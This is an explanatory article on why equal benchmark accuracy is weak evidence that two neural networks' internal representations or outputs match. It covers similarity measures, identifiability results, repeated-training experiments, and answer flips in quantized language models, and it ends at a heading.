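# Benchmark accuracy as a weak test of whether two representations match

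## What it means for two representations to match

Neural network similarity is the study of how similar two neural networks are in their outputs or in the internal activity that produces them. Much of its use is practical, because developers often replace a model with another that should be the same in every respect that matters, such as a copy compressed to run on cheaper hardware or a version with recent faults corrected. The usual evidence that the two models match is that they have about the same accuracy on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share a model gets right. Equal accuracy is easy to establish and report, but it leaves open most of what people want to know when they ask whether two models match, and it is very weak evidence that the two work the same way internally.

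### Layers, activations and the matrix they form

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, one for each artificial neuron. This list, or vector, of activations is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

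*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer. To get something they can compare, the researchers feed in n inputs, stop the computation after a chosen layer, and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of neurons in that layer. Each row is the whole layer's encoding of one input, and each column is one neuron's activity across all the inputs. With 1,000 sentences and a layer of 4,096 neurons, the matrix has about four million entries.

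A network has a separate representation for every layer, and each one also depends on the choice of inputs. In a language model, every position in the text has its own vector, so researchers must also choose whether to keep the last one, average them or use them all. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared 58 trained image classifiers, which produced 12,459 pairs of layers. A claim that two networks' representations match therefore needs to specify the layers and the inputs.

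### Four levels of match

People who say that two models are equivalent may mean any of four things.

- Same score. Both models get the same share of a benchmark right.
- Same answers. On each item, both models pick the same option, right or wrong.
- Same output probabilities. On each item, both models spread their confidence over the options in the same way. A classifier that gives "cat" 51% and one that gives it 99% return the same answer with very different probabilities.
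- Same internal representation. At a stated layer, both models encode the inputs in the same way.

Two classifiers that each label 90 of 100 images correctly have the same accuracy, but they may agree on every image or disagree on as many as twenty. They agree on every image if they fail on the same ten and give the same wrong labels, and they disagree on twenty if they have no failures in common.

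Identical probabilities give identical answers (ties aside), and identical answers give identical scores, but neither implication holds in reverse. Nearly identical probabilities can give different answers. If a model gives two options probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a shift of 0.2 percentage points is enough to swap its answer.

The internal representation is not part of this order, because the layers after the chosen one still have to turn activations into an output, and two networks can do that differently. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar representations can yield different outputs and similar outputs can come from different representations. If two models' outputs clearly differ, it is fairly safe to infer that their representations differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the gap.

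The levels also differ in what a tester needs. Comparing scores requires an answer key. A tester can compare answers or probabilities on unlabelled inputs, though comparing probabilities also requires an interface that reveals them. Comparing representations requires access to the activations, which most outsiders testing a commercial model lack. At every level, the result applies only to the inputs tested. High agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that inputs unlike the training data tend to widen the differences.

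Researchers group these levels into functional and representational similarity. Functional similarity, which covers scores, answers and probabilities, is the degree to which two models, or predictors built on two representations, give the same outputs on a stated task. Representational similarity is the degree to which two representations encode the same inputs in the same way, up to a stated class of transformations.

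Functional similarity depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega tested pairs of representations on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 100 fine classes and 20 broad ones. Functional similarity was at least as high on the broad classes as on the fine ones, with rare exceptions that they attributed to training noise. Two networks can keep the same information about whether a picture shows a fish or a flower but lose different details about which fish it is. Almudévar and Ortega treat representational similarity as the extreme case, where the task is to reconstruct the input itself. If each of two representations preserves everything about the input that the other does, the best possible predictors built on them will do equally well at any task that the input determines, though the networks' actual output layers may not.

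### Why a match is always "up to" something

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activations for any input can be plotted as a point on graph paper. The table gives invented activations for three photographs, and the same activations after three transformations.

| | Original | Neurons swapped | Rotated by about 53° | Second neuron × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (1.6, 3.8) | (4, 10) |
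| Dog | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (0.8, 4.4) | (4, 20) |
| Truck | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1, 10) |
| Distance, cat to dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Distance, cat to truck | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Swapping the neurons in a layer, which is a permutation, changes the matrix, but the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Reordering the next layer's weights to match gives a network with exactly the same outputs. Comparing the matrices number by number would therefore show a difference that isn't meaningful.

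A rotation goes further, since each new neuron is a blend of the two old ones, but it preserves the distances and angles between the photographs. Permutations, rotations, stretches and shears are all invertible linear maps, meaning linear maps that a second linear map can undo. Multiplying one neuron by ten is also an invertible linear map, but it changes the geometry. The cat's nearest neighbour used to be the dog, and now it is the truck. No information is lost, because the next layer can divide by ten to restore the original.

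A similarity measure's invariances are the transformations that don't change its score. A rotation-invariant measure gives a perfect score to any two of the original, swapped and rotated activations, because a permutation is a rotation or reflection. Only a measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps also gives the stretched version a perfect score.

Researchers disagree about how much a measure should ignore. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that a following linear layer could reverse any of them without changing the network's behaviour. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give a sharper version for language models in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Such a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the dot product of the final representation of the text so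 far and a vector belonging to the token. If the second coordinate is halved in every text vector and doubled in every token vector, all the dot products stay the same, so the two versions cannot be told apart from the output. Conversely, if two models of this kind give exactly equal probabilities for every input, and their vectors vary in enough directions, then their final representations must be linear maps of each other. This is not guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly equal.

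Klabunde and colleagues report two objections from Kornblith and co-workers to the rule that representations match whenever an invertible linear map relates them. The first is that training is not invariant to such maps. The second is that the rule breaks down when a layer has more neurons than the test has inputs, because an invertible linear map can then carry almost any representation onto almost any other. Someone who runs 1,000 sentences through a layer of 4,096 neurons and allows all these maps will find a match almost every time. Kornblith's group preferred to ignore only rotations and reflections. Sometimes even that is too permissive. If one axis is designed to run from "dark" to "bright", rotating it away destroys what made it useful.

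Model outputs can be compared column by column because each column has a fixed meaning. If a measure ignored the order of the columns, a model certain of "cat" would perfectly match a model certain of "truck".

### Occasions for judging a match

The question of whether two representations match comes up most often when someone replaces a model with a smaller or cheaper one. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, but the lower precision introduces a rounding error in nearly every weight. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as a small, efficient network that is as similar as possible to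 a large and expensive one. A quantized copy keeps the original's layers, so each has an obvious counterpart, but a student often has fewer and narrower layers than its teacher, and it may not be clear which to compare with which.

A business that has built a product around a model's answers needs the same answers from a replacement model, and equal benchmark scores don't show that it will get them. It also needs the same probabilities if its software acts on them, as a spam filter does when it holds back only messages it rates above 90% likely to be spam, or if the model writes text by sampling each token according to its probability. It usually doesn't need the same representation.

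A match is harder to define for an update because the developer wants something to change. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and it alters weights that also serve other purposes. The updated model should therefore give different answers on the target behaviour and the same answers elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, dated August 15 and October 3, after work on how the model responds to people in distress. Its main measure was whether a response broke the company's content policy. Comparing the two versions' scores on this measure is a suitable way to judge whether the update helped, but checking whether it also disturbed unrelated behaviour requires comparing their answers to unrelated prompts.

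A mistaken match could do the most harm when it is used to justify reusing a safety evaluation, and written policy on such reuse relies on benchmark scores. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page. Those providers must bring in independent external evaluators, but a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already found acceptable is exempt, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. To use the exemption for a given risk, a provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's benchmark scores, on both general and risk-specific abilities, must be no higher than the reference model's,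 within a negligible error. There must also be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer who trains three sizes of one model together and uses the safety case for the largest to cover a smaller one with similar safeguards.

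The score condition sets a ceiling, which is reasonable evidence about dangers that come from ability alone, since a model that does worse on questions about pathogens is probably no better at helping someone make one. A ceiling is poor evidence about refusals, which depend on how the model answers particular harmful requests, including requests that nobody put in the test. The condition on known differences catches only what somebody has already noticed. Companies have used similar criteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025), the company's policy at that time called for a comprehensive safety evaluation when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described the safeguards for that November's update as largely the same as GPT-5's, but the same safeguards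 may not produce the same answers on a changed model.

Interpretability tools are the case where we have to compare the internal representations themselves. Many of these tools are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and detect, for instance, whether a text is about an animal. A probe for the two-neuron layer above might report "animal" whenever the first neuron exceeds 2. It would classify all three photographs correctly from the original activations. After either the swap or the rotation, it would miss both animals, even though a rotation-invariant measure would score both changes as perfect matches. It would still work on the stretched activations, even though their distances are distorted. Moving a probe to another model unchanged requires the individual neurons to correspond. If we first fit a linear map between the two models, the representations only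 need to match up to that map.

Scientists also compare representations to find out whether separately trained networks converge on the same way of encoding the world. Good performance can't replace this comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which the better object-recognition models often agreed less well with human judgments of similarity. Klabunde and colleagues summarize the studies of convergence as finding that networks with different training are often at least partly similar. The measured similarity depends on which transformations are allowed when matching the representations. Almudévar and Ortega scored each of their pairs three times, allowing first rotations and reflections, then uniform scaling as well, then any linear map plus a shift. The score rose at each step for every pair, and it could hardly have fallen, since a wider class includes every fit that a narrower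 one allows. But some pairs that looked very different with only rotations and reflections looked nearly identical under the widest class, so two researchers with the same activations could report opposite findings about convergence and both be correct.

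## Why equal accuracy leaves the representation open

Two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ give different answers on at least |e₁ − e₂| of a benchmark's items and at most e₁ + e₂ (or all of them, if that sum is above 1). Two models that are each right on 90% of items can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. If their errors were independent, 18% of items would have a correct answer from only one model, which is close to the 20% maximum.

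Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, but the limit is tight only near the top of the scale. Two models that score 99% can disagree on at most 2% of items, while two that score 60% can disagree on as many as 80%. A score of 99% also means that the benchmark has few items hard enough to separate the models. A tester has to compare two models' answers item by item to find out how often they actually disagree.

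Even complete agreement, on every possible input and to the last decimal place, would leave the internal representation open.

### Identical outputs from different hidden layers

The simplest demonstration uses a network with two linear layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the hidden representation W₁x. The second multiplies that by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same for every input because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. But the hidden representation is now QW₁x.

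Here is a case with 2×2 matrices, each written row by row with a semicolon between the rows:

- Original network: W₁ = [1 1; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 1 1].
- Change: Q = [1 3; 0 1], so Q⁻¹ = [1 −3; 0 1].
- Rewritten network: QW₁ = [1 4; 0 1] and W₂Q⁻¹ = [1 −3; 1 −2].

In both networks the two matrices multiply to [1 1; 1 2].

| Input | Hidden layer, original | Hidden layer, rewritten | Output of both |
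|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B = (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| C = (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |

In the original hidden layer, A is at distance 1 from B and 2 from C. In the rewritten one, A is still at distance 2 from C but is now about 3.2 from B. Someone inspecting the hidden layers would group A with B in the first network and with C in the second, but no test of the outputs could distinguish the two networks.

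In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task optimally in a two-layer linear network. These solutions can differ in more than the choice of Q, because the hidden layer can also carry features of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels them out. Together, these two freedoms allow almost any hidden representation. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, the researchers found optimal weights for which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

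They call such representations task-agnostic, because the similarities between inputs depend on which of the many optimal weight settings the network has. In a task-specific representation, the training data determine all the similarities, so the representation can vary only by rotation or reflection. A network has a task-specific representation if, among all the optimal settings, it has the smallest overall weights, or the smallest overall hidden activations and second-layer weights. In the second case, items in the hierarchy task had more similar representations the closer they were in the hierarchy.

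Braun and colleagues then asked what would push a network towards a task-specific representation. Good generalization doesn't, because error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. A low error on held-out data therefore gives no information about the hidden layer. Robustness to input noise doesn't push the network that way either, because the expected extra loss from noise is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁, which is 7 for both networks above.

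Unlike low generalization error, robustness to noise in the weights constrains the representation. The hidden activations multiply any random change to W₂, and W₂ multiplies any random change to W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is proportional to the sum of the squared hidden activations plus the sum of the squared entries of W₂. For the three inputs in the table, this total is 12 + 3 = 15 in the original network and 27 + 15 = 42 in the rewritten one. Only task-specific solutions minimise it. Rounding a model's weights adds roughly this kind of noise, so two networks with identical outputs at full precision could plausibly lose different amounts of accuracy after quantization.

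Real networks have a nonlinear step between layers, often a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. This step rules out most choices of Q, leaving only reorderings of the neurons and positive rescalings of individual ones. But we can still add neurons with no outgoing connections, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and showed that such exact rewrites could replace its task-specific pattern of similarities with a task-agnostic one. When they required only that the predicted labels on the training set stay the same, they could reshape the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants.

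These constructions show that such representations are possible, but nobody expects ordinary training to produce them. Braun and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the usual training method, may favour small-norm solutions. Separately trained networks may even converge on a common representation, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes. But that convergence would have to come from the training process, since equal outputs don't require matching representations.

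### Equal and nearly equal probabilities

Exactly equal probabilities do fix one representation, the final one, up to a linear map. In a language model and in many classifiers, the probability of label or token y given input x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the final representation, a vector of M numbers, g(y) is a vector belonging to the label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. The linear identifiability theorem gives the exact requirement for two such models with the same M and equal probabilities. One of them must meet a diversity condition: its input representations, and its label vectors measured from a reference label, each vary in all M dimensions. Then there is a single invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every x, where f′ is the second model's final representation. The label vectors match up to a corresponding linear map.

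The core of the proof is to compare each label y with a reference label y₀. The normalising sum cancels in the difference log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), leaving f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If the models' probabilities are equal, so are these differences. Taking M suitable labels gives M linear equations relating f(x) to f′(x), and the diversity condition guarantees they have a unique solution.

The condition requires more labels than dimensions. The language model GPT-2 easily meets it, because its labels are about 50,000 tokens and its representation has at most a few thousand dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer doesn't meet it. The theorem applies only to the final representation, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem.

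A bigger difficulty is that separately trained models almost never give exactly equal probabilities. The standard measure of how close they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each label and averages these using the first model's probabilities as weights. It then averages over inputs, and is zero only if the models agree completely. Nielsen and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that the KL divergence can be as small as you like while the final representations remain far from any linear map of each other. Their construction goes as follows:

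1. Give every label a vector of the same length, each pointing in its own direction, like the numbers on a clock face.
2. Place each input's representation so that it points most nearly towards the vector of the label the model should predict. The inputs then form one cluster per label.
3. Make a second model by shuffling the label vectors among their positions and moving each cluster along with its label.
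4. Lengthen the label vectors in both models, leaving the inputs where they are.

After step 3 the models predict the same label for every input, but the clusters have different neighbours. A linear map can turn or stretch a clock face, but it can't swap the 3 and the 6 and leave the other numbers in place. Similarly, for a suitable shuffle of the clusters, no linear map relates the two arrangements. The models' outputs still differ measurably, because they rank different labels second. Step 4 lengthens the label vectors, so the top label takes nearly all the probability and differences among the other labels barely affect the KL divergence.

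Suppose one model gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 80% for "cat", 15% for "dog" and 5% for "truck", and another model swaps the probabilities for "dog" and "truck". The KL divergence between their outputs is about 0.11. If both models instead give "cat" 99.98%, and one splits the remaining 0.02% three to one in favor of "dog" while the other splits it three to one in favor of "truck", the divergence falls to about 0.0001, even though the models differ as much as before on whether the cat looks more like a dog or a truck.

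In one simulation, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations exactly and near 0 when they have no linear relation, never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss with entirely dissimilar representations.

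Something similar happens in training, at least in a small case. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a final representation of only two numbers. In one run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is good evidence that models can perform equally well with their clusters arranged differently. The two runs did not produce nearly equal probabilities, however, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions also probably makes shuffled clusters more common than in a full-sized model. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations,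 so the worst case may be less typical of large models.

To get a guarantee, the researchers needed a stricter distance between the models' outputs. Theirs compares log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. They rescale each label's log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs, then measure how much the gap between the two models varies. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged and keep the worst result. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only when ε is small. With two dimensions, ε must be below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, ε must be below about 0.00012.

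A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance based on the logits, which are the raw scores f(x)·g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities. If d is the root-mean-square distance between two models' logit vectors, then the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the M directions they occupy. A small KL divergence implies a small d if every label's probability is at least τ, but the conversion multiplies the KL divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

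The same paper has some of the clearest evidence that this matters for distillation. The researchers trained teachers on artificial images of birds, each with one of 33 class labels and one of 33 visible attributes such as crest colour. They then trained students to imitate a teacher's class probabilities, minimising the KL divergence for some and the difference in logits for others. Finally, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each model's final representation. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

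| | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL students were slightly more accurate than their teacher but had lost almost all the information about the attribute that a linear probe could use. Part of the gap between them and the students trained on logits may come from how well each kind of training worked, because the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The final representation had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the comparison on language models. They also note that if the teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student that matches the logits learns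 the noise.

### Matches on fine and coarse tasks

In the bird experiment, two models match on naming the class but not on naming the attribute. Almudévar and Ortega worked out when a match on one task implies a match on another. They define two representations as matching on a task if, once you know either one, the other adds no information about the right answer. Suppose two representations match in this sense on a task with 100 classes, and a second task asks only which of 20 broader groups the class belongs to. They must also match on the second task. The group is a function of the class, so a representation that adds no information about the class can't add any about the group.

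A match on the coarse task doesn't carry over to the finer one, because the coarse task ignores details that only one of the representations may keep. The fine-to-coarse result also holds when the predictors have limited power, provided that merging a permitted predictor's answers into broader groups always gives another permitted predictor.

In their CIFAR-100 test of this rule, Almudévar and Ortega froze the networks they had trained on the 100 classes and trained only a new linear output layer for the 20 groups, so both sets of scores came from the same representations. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Pairs of layers with very high representational similarity nearly always had high functional similarity, but many pairs with high functional similarity had low representational similarity. All the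 networks were image classifiers, and none was a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

The rule does not apply to accuracy scores. Two models could each name 90 of 100 animals and plants correctly, with the first making all its errors within a group, such as calling a shark a ray, and the second making all its errors across groups, such as calling a shark a tulip. On the coarse task of telling animals from plants, the first would score 100% and the second 90%. A match in information, or in answers to individual items, carries over from the fine task to the coarse one, but equal accuracy on the fine task doesn't establish either kind of match.

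This is a reason to prefer the most fine-grained test available. A multiple-choice benchmark with four options is a very coarse task for a language model, and a match on it implies nothing about the tens of thousands of probabilities the model computes for the next token.

### Equal scores from repeated training runs

Nothing so far shows how much trained networks differ when nobody deliberately makes them differ. The classic experiments repeat a training run with a different random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

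McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began from the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models disagreed on an average of only 6.9% of items, though at that accuracy the figure could have been as high as about 32%. Of the 9,815 items, 6,526 were labeled correctly by every model and 526 were labeled incorrectly by every model.

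These 100 models were copies of one model by the usual standards. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words. A model that uses it will label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as implied by "the doctor visited the lawyer". Accuracy on items with subject and object swapped like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The shortcut usually gives the right answer on MNLI, so accuracy on that benchmark could hardly distinguish the models that depended on it from those that had learned some grammar.

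The split also shows up in the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and co-workers, who found that dividing the 100 models by their HANS scores gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by loss basin. A loss basin is a region of weight settings that all perform well, separated from other basins by settings that perform badly. So the models that used grammar and those that used the shortcut were two distinct solutions with the same test score.

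D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general phenomenon, calling a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The faults that underspecification causes differ from run to run, whereas misleading training data, such as skin photographs in which doctors have inked around the suspicious lesions, should give every run the same fault.

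The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photos, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. The table gives the mean accuracy on ordinary images and on three harder sets, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet, one of the harder sets, contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

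| | Ordinary images | Heavily pixelated | Heavily altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy that scored best on ordinary images would not have helped much, because those scores were at best weakly correlated with scores on the altered images. Two ResNet copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary images on average, though their accuracies were almost identical. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51% of images, but much of that increase is expected, since models that are wrong more often can disagree on more images.

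D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in systems meant for clinics. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on images from familiar types. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also trained multiple copies of BERT, and the copies' reliance on gender stereotypes varied a lot even though every copy resolved between 96.0% and 96.5% of ambiguous pronouns correctly.

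These models are small and old by current standards, so the numbers aren't estimates for current ones, though D'Amour and colleagues found that the problem persisted in BiT, which was close to the state of the art at the time. The experiments are also indirect evidence about representations, because they measured behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and that behaviour can differ because of the last layer alone.

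### Networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose entire behaviour and representation are visible at once. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is a complete record of what the network does. Each hidden neuron's activation across all the pixels is also a picture.

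One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, with no fixed goal. Over many generations, they bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture, gave it new random weights and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

The two networks' hidden layers differ. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output layer. The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed one eye and left the rest of the skull intact, while changing every weight they varied in the trained network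 distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, in large models as well as small ones.

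The trained network still looked disordered when the researchers examined its activations along other axes, and when they varied its weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. This is fairly convincing evidence that the two networks are organised differently, and that the trained one doesn't just contain the same tidy features in a rotated form, spread across many neurons. The case for extending this to large models is much weaker, because each network draws only one picture, the tidy one came from a very unusual process, and much of the argument about language models rests on analogy. In one example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. A fractured concept of addition would explain this, but other explanations would fit as well.

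Later evidence is mixed. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), networks conventionally trained on next-token prediction separated independent factors in the data, even when they had enough room to represent them jointly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the hypothesis's original proponents, acknowledge in *Are UFOs Real?* that large language models have orderly internal structures for things like counting and the days of the week. But they also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and sparsely covered ones in fragments. If so, two models could match on common material and differ on rare material, where benchmarks have the fewest items.

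Sheppard and colleagues also deliberately changed the representation in a network trained to draw a butterfly. They trained a second, small network to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first for activations that were hard to compress. With this penalty, the first network developed visibly more regular hidden patterns but still drew almost exactly the same butterfly.

The other experiment used a small Transformer learning division modulo 97. Without the penalty, it reached 99% accuracy on its training problems in under 1,000 steps, then stayed near 0% on new problems for tens of thousands of steps before suddenly learning to solve them. During that plateau, regular patterns gradually formed in its activations. Two snapshots from this period would have had the same scores on both training and new problems but noticeably different representations. With the penalty, the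 median time to learn to solve new problems fell from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

Differences that don't affect a model's output can affect how it responds to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that compute the same function, the absolute value of x. In some, built by hand, a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. The others learned the function by ordinary training. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned each network towards a slightly different slope and back, using only positive values of x, and then tested it on negative values. The hand-built networks kept the original function much better, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over trained copies that drew the same pictures. The advantage depended on making small changes that suited the network's structure. When the new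 slope was too far from the old one, fine-tuning could break the hand-built networks too.

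## Comparing two models answer by answer

Many differences that are not visible in a benchmark score show up in the individual answers, which are easy to compare. The tester runs both models on the same items, marks each answer right or wrong, and sorts the items into a four-cell table by which models answered correctly.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares two 4-bit versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. One version was made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, two popular quantization methods that use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. Its percentages, given below, are averages over five calibration samples.

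| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ right | 65.16% | 9.12% | 74.28% |
| GPTQ wrong | 8.54% | 17.18% | 25.72% |
| Total | 73.70% | 26.30% | 100% |

One model is right and the other wrong on 9.12% of items, and the reverse is true on 8.54%. Because these items mostly cancel out, the accuracies differ by only 0.58 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of items that exactly one model gets right, is the sum of the two figures, 17.66%, or more than one item in six.

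The flip rate excludes problems where both versions were wrong but gave different answers, which made up 11.0% of the total. When these are included, the two versions' final answers differed on 28.7% of the problems.

### Why opposite flips nearly balance

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the flip rate as a measure of compression in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They applied six quantization schemes to several language models and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but flip rates reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per weight, had negligibly few flips. When they removed a model's last layers one after another, accuracy hardly changed while flips rose almost linearly.

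The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about them, and partly because two models seldom produce exactly the same wrong text on open-ended tasks, so including these changes would inflate the count. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including them would have raised the count by 43%.

Compression surprisingly corrects about as many answers as it spoils. It adds errors, so one would expect it to spoil far more, especially on four-option questions, where a random change from a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of giving the right one.

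Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance swaps the two only if the margin is small, and models have smaller margins when they are wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on questions it got wrong. After 4-bit quantization with one common method, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed.

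If such a model is right on 65% of the questions, it loses about 3.3 points of accuracy from right answers that change. Wrong answers on another 4.6% of the questions also change, and if a third of them land on the right option, the model regains 1.5 points. The actual share is higher than a third because the remaining options are not equally likely, and the right one is presumably often the runner-up. If half of them land on the right option, the model regains 2.3 points and its accuracy falls by only one point. So the margins explain most of the balance between losses and gains, but they don't explain a perfect balance.

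Users may not mind flips if as many answers improve as get worse. Dutta and colleagues accept this objection to counting flips when the benchmark closely resembles what the model will be used for, but otherwise they treat flips as a sign of wider change. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded 80 two-turn conversations, the compressed models with many flips wrote clearly worse replies than the originals.

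### Flips in published evaluations

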